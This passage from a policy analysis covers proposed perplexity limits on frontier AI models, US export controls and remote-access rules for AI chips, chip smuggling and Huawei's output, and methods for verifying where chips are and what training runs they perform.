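OpenAI also published its own record of loss for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the loss, or log-perplexity, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. OpenAI measured it on a fixed set of its own code that the models had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

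Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and to loosen those limits as safety methods improve. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

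A perplexity limit has a clear advantage over a compute limit because it accounts for gains in efficiency. A lab that finds a training method ten times as efficient can train a much better model without using more FLOP, so a compute limit wouldn't stop it. A perplexity limit would still apply, because the improvement would lower the model's loss and therefore its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator who prefers perplexity because so much of the recent acceleration has come from efficiency.

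Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it is measured before reinforcement learning and so misses much of what makes the finished model capable. He also warned that a limit on loss would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and that labs could use the time to find better training methods.

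OpenAI's models support the first of these points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are from the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point gap is equivalent to about a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, by the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use. According to Mowshowitz, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed OpenAI while it developed reasoning models.

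*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) illustrates how a lab could cheat such a limit. The lab could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on normal text would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick at once but might miss a subtler one. Even without cheating, perplexity is difficult to compare across labs because they divide text into tokens differently, though a shared test set would help.

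Larsen and colleagues also worry that labs could keep improving their methods while they waited, without using them in a large run, then make a sudden jump when the perplexity limit loosened or someone broke it. A limit on compute has the same weakness. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a competent third party enforced it, and they would like it to also cover research on new training methods.

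Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than this exchange might suggest, since Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone and acknowledged that it doesn't account for later training. Deciding who takes the measurement is a harder problem for both. A cloud company can count a customer's chip-hours without seeing the model, but measuring loss requires access to the model, and checking for tricks requires access to the training data and code.

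## Export controls on chips and on rented compute

Compute thresholds place duties on companies that train AI models. Export controls apply earlier, when a company buys the chips, and since November 2026 they also affect who can rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the US rules. It can restrict sales to buyers worldwide because American companies design most AI chips, and factories elsewhere need American equipment and software to make them.

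### How BIS measures a chip

BIS measures a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

TPP uses a chip's dense speed, which excludes any gain from skipping zeros. An H100 does 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. It does twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. TPP therefore avoids the ambiguity of the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order.

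If the formats give different results, the highest result counts. This matters for the GB300, whose peak speed is higher than the GB200's only at 4 bits.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,370 | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,500 | 3.2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6.0 TB/s |
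| Blackwell chip in a GB200 | 40,000 | 8 TB/s |
| Blackwell chip in a GB300 | 60,000 | 8 TB/s |

A supplier needs a licence to send a chip above the limits to certain countries, companies or uses. The requirement covers the first export, a later shipment from one foreign country to another, and a transfer between two companies in the same country. Officials decide on applications under a separate review policy. They reject almost every application under a presumption of denial, but an applicant has a real chance under case-by-case review. The government can therefore change who gets chips by changing the review policy, even if the same chips still need a licence.

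The rules also cover foreign-made chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan needs the same licence as an American one if its production relied on certain American technology, as practically every advanced AI chip's does. Since January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also presumed that an advanced processor from a foreign factory is a restricted data-centre chip. A manufacturer could overcome this presumption in three ways, which depended on BIS having approved or authorised the chip's designer or approved the company that packages it (BIS, 2026).

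### From the first controls to the H200

The controls of October 2022 applied to fast chips only if their links were also fast. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, which DeepSeek used to train V3. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition and covered any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800. It also covered some slower chips with high performance for their size, to stop buyers from combining many small ones instead.

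Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay just below the new limits. It has 15% of the H100's TPP but more memory bandwidth, so it is poor for training but good for decoding, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. In April 2025, the government began requiring licences for the H20 too.

By then, the Biden administration had published the much broader AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. It divided the world into three tiers, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The bottom tier was Macau and the countries in group D:5, which are under a US arms embargo and include China, Russia and Iran. Each country in the middle tier would have had a quota of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, and could have doubled it by signing an agreement with the United States. An exception for small orders would have allowed each customer up to 26.9 million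 TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also introduced controls on the parameters of some closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Kharon, a company that tracks sanctions and trade risks, quotes BIS as saying that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

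In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) loosened the controls on China itself. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and the MI325X qualify, but a Blackwell chip is well over both limits. According to the law firm Pillsbury, exports of a product to China can't exceed 50% of its US sales, sellers have to check their customers, and a US laboratory has to test the chips. Because of the testing requirement, chips from TSMC enter the United States before they go to China. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links this route to a 25% import tariff, which carries out President Trump's plan to take a quarter of the revenue.

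The Bureau of Industry and Security did not extend the easier policy to Chinese companies' operations abroad and kept the presumption of denial for them. But when the government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it left doubt about whether sales to these operations needed a licence at all. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that Commerce settled this in May 2026 by publishing guidance that it would enforce the licence requirement for companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had, and it is unclear how many they had bought in the intervening year.

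Chinese companies could still rent chips owned by others. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 BIS opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that selling computing time over a network is not an export. The chip stays where it is, and the customer receives only results.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts compute rentals by controlling the supply of chips to data centres. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based there, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by renting through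 a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will review applications case by case, so some rentals may continue.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule sets the limit for a significant volume at 12 million TPP in total at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. An operator with several sites may therefore have to add up its Chinese customers' compute at all of them.

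If a data centre starts to serve Chinese companies above the limit after the chips are sold, its owner or operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers, although US rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content.

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. The exemption covers part of the ordinary business of companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, but it will be hard to enforce because many of the same chips can also run language models.

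Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". Losing access to the next generation of Nvidia's chips would be a serious penalty for an operator that plans to keep buying them. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may dispute what action BIS can take against them.

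The other main part of the rule requires a licence for any advanced chip going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is. BIS describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add more countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes this reporting as a monthly duty. Microsoft could therefore bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company building a similar data centre there would need one.

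The rule also makes it harder for foreign factories to overcome the presumption about advanced processors if the designer is in a country subject to licence requirements. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the US export system.

The rule took effect immediately, with a 30-day allowance for some shipments already on their way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will accept public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS didn't write.

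### How much compute is 12 million TPP?

The limit allows far fewer new chips than old ones:

| Chip | TPP | Chips at the limit | Racks at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | about 750 | – |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 300 | 4.2 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 | 2.8 |
| Vera Rubin, by its 8-bit speed | 140,000 | 86 | 1.2 |

Including cooling, 300 GB200 chips need less than one megawatt, so they would fit in a corner of an ordinary data centre. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) concludes that the 300-chip limit covers almost any AI data centre. The limit is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer in most countries buy each year without a licence.

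A customer that stayed at the limit could not train a frontier model. In 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP equals a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the main training phase of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model would take

(9.7 × 10^24) / (0.4 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.2 × 10^7 seconds,

or just over a year. DeepSeek-V3 would take about four months. DeepSeek's own cluster for V3 had a TPP of 32 million, nearly three times the limit.

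The limit restricts serving less than training, because each copy of a model needs only a small group of chips. At the speeds SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek R1, 300 GB200s could process about 2 million tokens a second while giving each user 100 tokens a second. A Chinese company might also rent just under 300 chips at each of several unconnected sites. A training run across those sites would probably make them "linked", but running separate copies of a chatbot might not. BIS could close this gap by counting all the compute that a customer rents, but each data centre operator would then need to know how much the customer was renting from competitors.

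### Effects in the first weeks

Lenders reacted before any data centre had to close. On 25 November, Bloomberg reported that banks and funds had slowed or paused financing for Asian data centres that serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*). Four loans totalling $7.8 billion were delayed, under extra review or short of lenders, and banks were asking for contract terms that cover export controls. Bloomberg reported no cancellations.

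At Colossus 2's cost per chip, $7.8 billion would pay for about 94,000 Blackwell chips, including their buildings and power equipment. That is a lot of compute for Chinese labs to lose, but the loans may cover only part of each project, and the operators could look for other customers.

Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Sudden chill amid a boom* (Mustaffa, 2026). Projects that rely on AI demand from Chinese companies are now at risk. Garcia Herrero writes that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia, so operators there can't easily replace them.

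Reuters reported in November that delays were expected at Z.ai and Moonshot, two Chinese AI labs. Chips are only part of the reason, as American companies have also been trying to block distillation of their models. The two causes are hard to separate, because a lab that can't use a competitor's answers has to generate and check more training data itself, which takes compute. But the November rule can't explain much of any delay this year, since existing rentals can continue until February.

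### Smuggled chips and Megaspeed

Diversion means chips end up with a buyer or in a country that the licence rules don't allow. Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was not diversion if the owner had bought them legally, so figures for Chinese use of American chips abroad are a poor measure of smuggling.

Court cases confirm some smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, which would be about 4,700 chips at $34,000 each. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because so little of the trade is discovered.

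Huawei obtained even more silicon through a factory order. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for Huawei's Ascend chips through intermediaries. Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so the order could be enough for a million chips. The case helps explain why BIS now makes factories check who designed a chip.

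Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is a more disputed case. According to Stan, US officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. The Information alleges that ties between Nvidia and a former Megaspeed executive enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. The US government has blacklisted the company, and CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia has told data centres not to host it or provide it with services. These reports don't establish how many chips physically entered China. The alleged sales could include chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and were rented to Chinese customers, which may have been legal at the time.

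There has also been a report of a GB300 rack in Shanghai. If it is accurate, at least one of Nvidia's newest systems has entered China, even though Blackwell chips don't qualify for the more lenient export policy for H200s. A rack weighs well over a tonne and needs liquid cooling, so moving one takes more organisation than hiding a few H100s in luggage. But a single rack has only 72 chips, too few to matter for frontier training. Nor can we infer from its presence who shipped it or whether others followed.

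A blacklisted company can also trade through subsidiaries that aren't on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a rule in September 2025 to cover such affiliates, then suspended it. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The November rule partly makes up for this by taking the ultimate parent into account, but only for companies from D:5 countries and Macau. Smugglers can also lie about who owns a company and where its servers are, and paperwork alone can't show where the chips went.

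### Huawei's chips

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. Its Ascend 910C has about 80% of the total processing performance (TPP) of an H100 and just under a third of that of a GB200 chip. Huawei makes up for the slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 reaches about 300 PFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, 1.7 times as much as a GB200 rack, but it uses more than five times as many chips and more than four times as much power. A country with plenty of electricity may accept that trade-off.

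In September 2025 Huawei announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a far larger system planned for the end of 2026. It would connect 8,192 chips and reach 8,000 PFLOP/s at 8 bits, the same as 22 GB200 racks. Each chip would have a TPP of about 8,000, half that of an H100 and less than the 910C's. Huawei's plans therefore depend more on better links between chips and on making enough of them than on catching up with the performance of Nvidia's individual chips.

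Huawei's harder problem is making enough chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), those chips would equal about 470,000 H100s, less than 4% of the compute that chip companies sold worldwide in 2025. The 600,000 figure is an old production target, and Huawei also makes other models, so its actual output could differ a lot. But even twice that output would leave China heavily dependent on foreign chips.

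China can't expand chip production quickly because the United States and its allies also restrict the tools and parts it needs. Chinese factories can't buy ASML's most advanced machines, so they print fine circuits with older ones in more steps, which costs more and ruins more chips. The United States has also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024.

The United States has also tried to limit demand for Huawei's chips. In May 2025, Commerce published guidance that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). Commerce argues that Huawei makes them with American technology it has no licence to use. A company in Malaysia that loses access to Nvidia's chips therefore takes a legal risk by buying Huawei's instead.

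### How much time the controls gain

Supporters of the controls mainly want to keep China from using American chips to build better weapons and surveillance systems or to take the lead in AI. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the dangers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's best chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". Restricting rentals follows from that aim, because a Chinese lab can train the same model on rented chips in Malaysia as on chips in Beijing.

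The controls can delay Chinese labs but probably can't stop them. Suppose a lab is behind by a factor g in effective compute, which combines chips with the efficiency of training methods, and its own effective compute grows by a factor r each year. It reaches the leader's current level after

delay in years = ln g / ln r.

If compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, their product, r, is 15, and a tenfold gap takes 10 months to close. If the controls cut r to 7.5, the same gap takes 14 months. The leader keeps advancing in the meantime, so slower growth under the controls also widens the gap each year.

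Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. By this formula, a seven-month lag corresponds to only about a fivefold gap in compute. Yet Grok 4's training run used some 50 times as much compute as the main phase of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Chinese labs appear to make up much of their disadvantage in chips through efficient designs, borrowed methods and distillation. They would probably trail by some months even without export controls, so US policy causes only part of the delay.

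A delay of months is more valuable if AI progress is fast, or if the leading country uses the time to improve its defences. The controls also limit how widely China can use AI. A lab may match a rival's model after seven months and still have too few chips to serve it to hundreds of millions of people or run millions of agents. This reason for the controls doesn't depend on a lag in model quality, and it is getting stronger as serving models becomes more important.

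### The costs

Nvidia loses sales in China because of export controls, and it took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 chips and purchase commitments after the April 2025 restriction. But the loss is smaller while demand for advanced chips exceeds supply, because selling a Blackwell chip to China then mostly means one fewer for another buyer. By this reasoning, the H200 is a more reasonable export because leading labs have begun to give theirs up, although the memory it uses is still scarce.

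A more serious objection is that export controls push China to build its own chip industry. A Chinese company that can't rely on Nvidia has good reason to buy Huawei's chips and adapt its software to them, and each large order helps Huawei improve. Nvidia's software is one of its main advantages, and customers who have moved away from it would be hard to win back.

But the Chinese government wants to replace American chips in any case. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that regulators had told large technology companies to stop buying one of the Nvidia chips designed for China. A looser American policy might therefore slow Huawei's growth only a little, while giving Chinese labs better hardware during the years when Huawei can't make enough chips. Without restrictions on chipmaking tools, the extra demand for Chinese chips would increase their production much faster.

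The controls also burden countries outside the dispute. A Malaysian or Brazilian company with no Chinese customers now needs a licence that its American competitors don't. The requirement gives US cloud companies an advantage in those markets and lets Washington decide which local data centres grow. The administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule partly because it offended second-tier countries, and the new rule treats five of them similarly, though without a national quota. Their governments may cooperate to keep American investment, as Malaysia's advice on Megaspeed suggests, or look for suppliers that can't cut them off.

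Frequent rule changes add to the cost. A data centre takes one to four years to build, but US policies on renting compute, foreign subsidiaries and the H200 all changed within 2026. More changes could follow, since members of Congress want to add several export controls to the annual defence bill (Wen, 2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*). Investors have to price in the risk that the rules may change again before a building opens.

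## Verifying where chips are and how they are used

To enforce export controls, BIS has to find out where chips are and who uses them. An international limit on training would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would also have to learn what the chips had computed and whether anyone was hiding a cluster.

### Where a chip is

A fast reply to a message shows that a chip is close to the sender. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip. A trusted server at a known location sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. The signature identifies the chip, and the owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the number is random. No signal travels faster than light, so if the exchange takes t seconds, the chip's distance from the server is

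d ≤ c × t / 2,

where c is 300,000 kilometres a second.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip that should be in Malaysia and gets a reply 6 milliseconds later. The chip can be at most 900 kilometres away, because the signal can't travel faster than light. It is probably less than 600 kilometres away, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there or on the Chinese mainland.

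Busy networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, so a slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away. Making a distant chip seem close is difficult, because forwarding the number to a chip in China only adds to the delay. A cheater would instead have to extract the chip's key and put it in a device near the server. The check also needs servers close to the chips. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a server there would need replies in under a millisecond to rule out a chip in China, which leaves little time to calculate a signature.

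The method works on existing hardware. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia's own version estimates which country a chip is in from signed data and network delays (*Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*, Outlook Business). Nvidia introduced it as an option, starting with Blackwell chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to run the Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also send inspectors to check sites, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026). Cloud providers in Southeast Asia reportedly have to join the monitoring programme to become official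 Nvidia partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Even if these were all GB200 chips, 100,000 would equal only about 1% of the compute that chip companies had sold by the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, but smugglers won't install the software. Nvidia also has a conflict of interest, since it would be investigating its own customers. Its new compliance chief will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and to the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*).

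### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of check on exported chips. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported the original plan in May. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists acceptable methods, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and timed replies to a trusted server.

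The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises that version for giving the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and for proposing "periodic" audits instead of random ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the second criticism is sound, because an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand.

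The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Two weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which supports Foster's account, at least for checks that only have to identify the country a chip is in.

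By July 2026, supporters of the Chip Security Act expected to attach it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the act among the bill's three chip measures. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days.

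If the bill passes in December with the March version's one-year deadline, Commerce would have until the end of 2027 to impose the requirement. The March version covers chips being exported or transferred, so it apparently wouldn't apply to chips already in foreign data centres that stay there.

### Who is using it

A location check can't show whether the company renting a chip in Malaysia is Malaysian or Chinese. The cloud provider has to find that out by collecting registration documents and payment details, checking names against government blacklists, and tracing the owners up to the ultimate parent company. BIS's November rule makes the last step essential, and Nvidia plans to apply the rule's rental restrictions worldwide, according to Martin.

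Identity checks fail when a front company lies convincingly or resells its computing time. A customer can also rent from several providers so that none of them sees the total. But large jobs are hard to disguise because someone has to pay for them. At $10 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 GB200 chips for a year costs $88 million, so a provider should be suspicious if a new company with no obvious business wants to rent that many.

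A provider can also use the number of chip-hours to calculate an upper limit on a customer's compute, without reading the customer's data. Ten GB200 racks could do at most 5.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, even at their 4-bit peak, so a customer who rented only those racks for that period can't have reached California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

Power use and network traffic give further clues about whether chips are training or serving models. In a large training run, the chips work in sync, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, and each training step brings a burst of traffic between racks. Serving uses many small groups of chips that work independently, and demand follows users' waking hours. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says that such measurements may distinguish development from deployment, but are too coarse to enforce rules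 about particular kinds of either. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because much of it looks like serving. A customer could also run useless calculations to hide the pattern.

### What it computed

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check training runs without showing inspectors the model or its data. At random moments, firmware on each chip would pause the work and copy the part of the model in the chip's memory. The owner would keep this snapshot, and the firmware would record only the snapshot's hash, a short code that practically no other data would produce. The timing would be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each snapshot.

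The owner would also keep a record of every training run, including the data in the order it was used, the settings, the random seed and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors would choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a matching snapshot and the record of the training run that produced it. Inspectors could then repeat a few short stretches of the run on a small, isolated "trusted cluster" that both sides had checked. They would compare the results with the saved copies, allowing for small differences between machines.

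One incriminating chip is enough to expose a run. If a fraction x of all chips have a snapshot from it, the chance that s random samples all miss it is (1 − x)^s. To find it with probability p, inspectors need

s = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x).

The table uses Shavit's assumptions of one snapshot per chip every ten days, inspection within 30 days and a 90% chance of detection. It applies them to a world stock of 10 million GB200 chips, which would provide about a quarter more compute than chip companies had sold by the end of 2025.

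| Training limit | GB200 chips needed to reach it in a year, at peak speed | Chips to inspect each year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 127 | 191,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,270 | 19,100 |
| 5 × 10^27 FLOP | 63,400 | 380 |

Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. Inspecting 380 chips a year would therefore be easy, but inspecting 191,000 would take about 190 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had about 280 in 2021. Faster chips make detection harder, because a run of a given size uses fewer of them. The scheme also guarantees this detection rate only for runs of at least twice the limit, since snapshots from before a run crosses the limit don't prove a violation.

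Snapshots could slow very large runs. If each chip took one every ten days, a cluster of 100,000 chips would take one every 8.6 seconds. If each snapshot paused the whole run for a second, the run would lose more than a tenth of its time. Taking snapshots a tenth as often would cut the loss to about 1%, but inspectors would then have to check about 1,400 chips a year instead of 380 to enforce the highest limit in the table.

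False records are a more serious problem. Researchers have already fooled earlier methods for proving how someone trained a model, and Shavit leaves finding a secure method as an open problem. A government might spend twice the cost of a run to fake its record. Inspectors could make faking harder by requiring the owner to commit to the settings and data before training starts. That doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, which creates its data during the run. Some chips would also need exemptions for other work, such as climate modelling, until inspectors could reliably tell that work from AI training.

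### Whether anyone is hiding a cluster

None of this helps if inspectors don't know that a cluster exists. They can find clusters by their electricity use and the heat they release. Satellites show the construction work that Epoch AI tracks, and may also pick up this heat in infrared images.

For the same amount of compute, GB200 racks are harder to spot than older servers. By the power allowances Epoch AI uses, 40,000 GB200 chips draw about 84 megawatts, compared with 145 megawatts for the 100,000 H100s they can replace. They also fill 556 racks instead of about 3,100. Liquid cooling could also let an owner release the heat into a river or the sea, with less equipment on the roof. But fewer existing buildings can house the racks, and the suppliers of their cooling and power equipment would know about the site.

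How easily a country can hide a training site depends more on the site's size than on the type of rack. A run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP within a year would take about 160,000 GB200 chips at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, and their computing equipment would draw about 330 megawatts. A country would struggle to hide such a site, although it might pass it off as a factory. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take only 44 racks and less than 10 megawatts, which could fit inside an ordinary industrial building. Baker and colleagues warn that underwater sites and training spread over many small clusters would also be hard to detect with satellites and inspections.

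A registry of chips would be a better way to find small clusters. Shavit proposes monitoring the factories that make advanced chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023, and tracking each chip through packaging to its final owner. Random inspections would confirm that owners still had their chips. If some went missing, suspicion would fall on the last holder. But every country with such a factory, including China, would have to take part. The registry would also have to record who really ordered each chip, which intermediaries can hide, as they did when TSMC unknowingly made chips for Huawei.

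### What an international limit would need

Baker and colleagues divide verifying an agreement into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that countries accurately declare their training runs and other large uses of compute, that these uses follow the rules, that known data centres run no undeclared large jobs, and that no large clusters are hidden. A country that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so excellent monitoring of known sites achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

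The same paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification. In principle, each could cover all four parts.

| Layer | How it would work | Suitable for existing chips? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep signed records of their work | Only if the features are secure enough | Attackers have often broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data that chips exchange | Partly | Full coverage needs redesigned hardware |
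| Power and other sensors | Inspectors compare readings with the declared work | Yes | Small jobs fit within the margin of error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Yes | A violator may need only a few loyal staff |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Yes | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Yes | Other countries can't easily check it |

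GB200 racks make it harder to monitor how chips are used with network taps. Taps would be easier to install on the scale-out network than on NVLink, but inspectors would then miss the traffic inside each rack, which is most of the traffic in a well-planned run.

If power sensors can't account for 10% of the work on a cluster of 100,000 GB200 chips, the operator could secretly use 10,000 of them. Those chips would perform 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. That is almost eight times the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but less than 2% of the 5 × 10^27 FLOP that a frontier run may now take. Sensors could therefore help to enforce a limit near the frontier long before they could enforce one at the EU threshold.

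Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence gathering could start soonest because they need no new technology. Large projects involve many potential witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google 1,254 to Gemini, not counting many of the people who build and maintain data centres. These numbers could fall as AI does more of the engineering.

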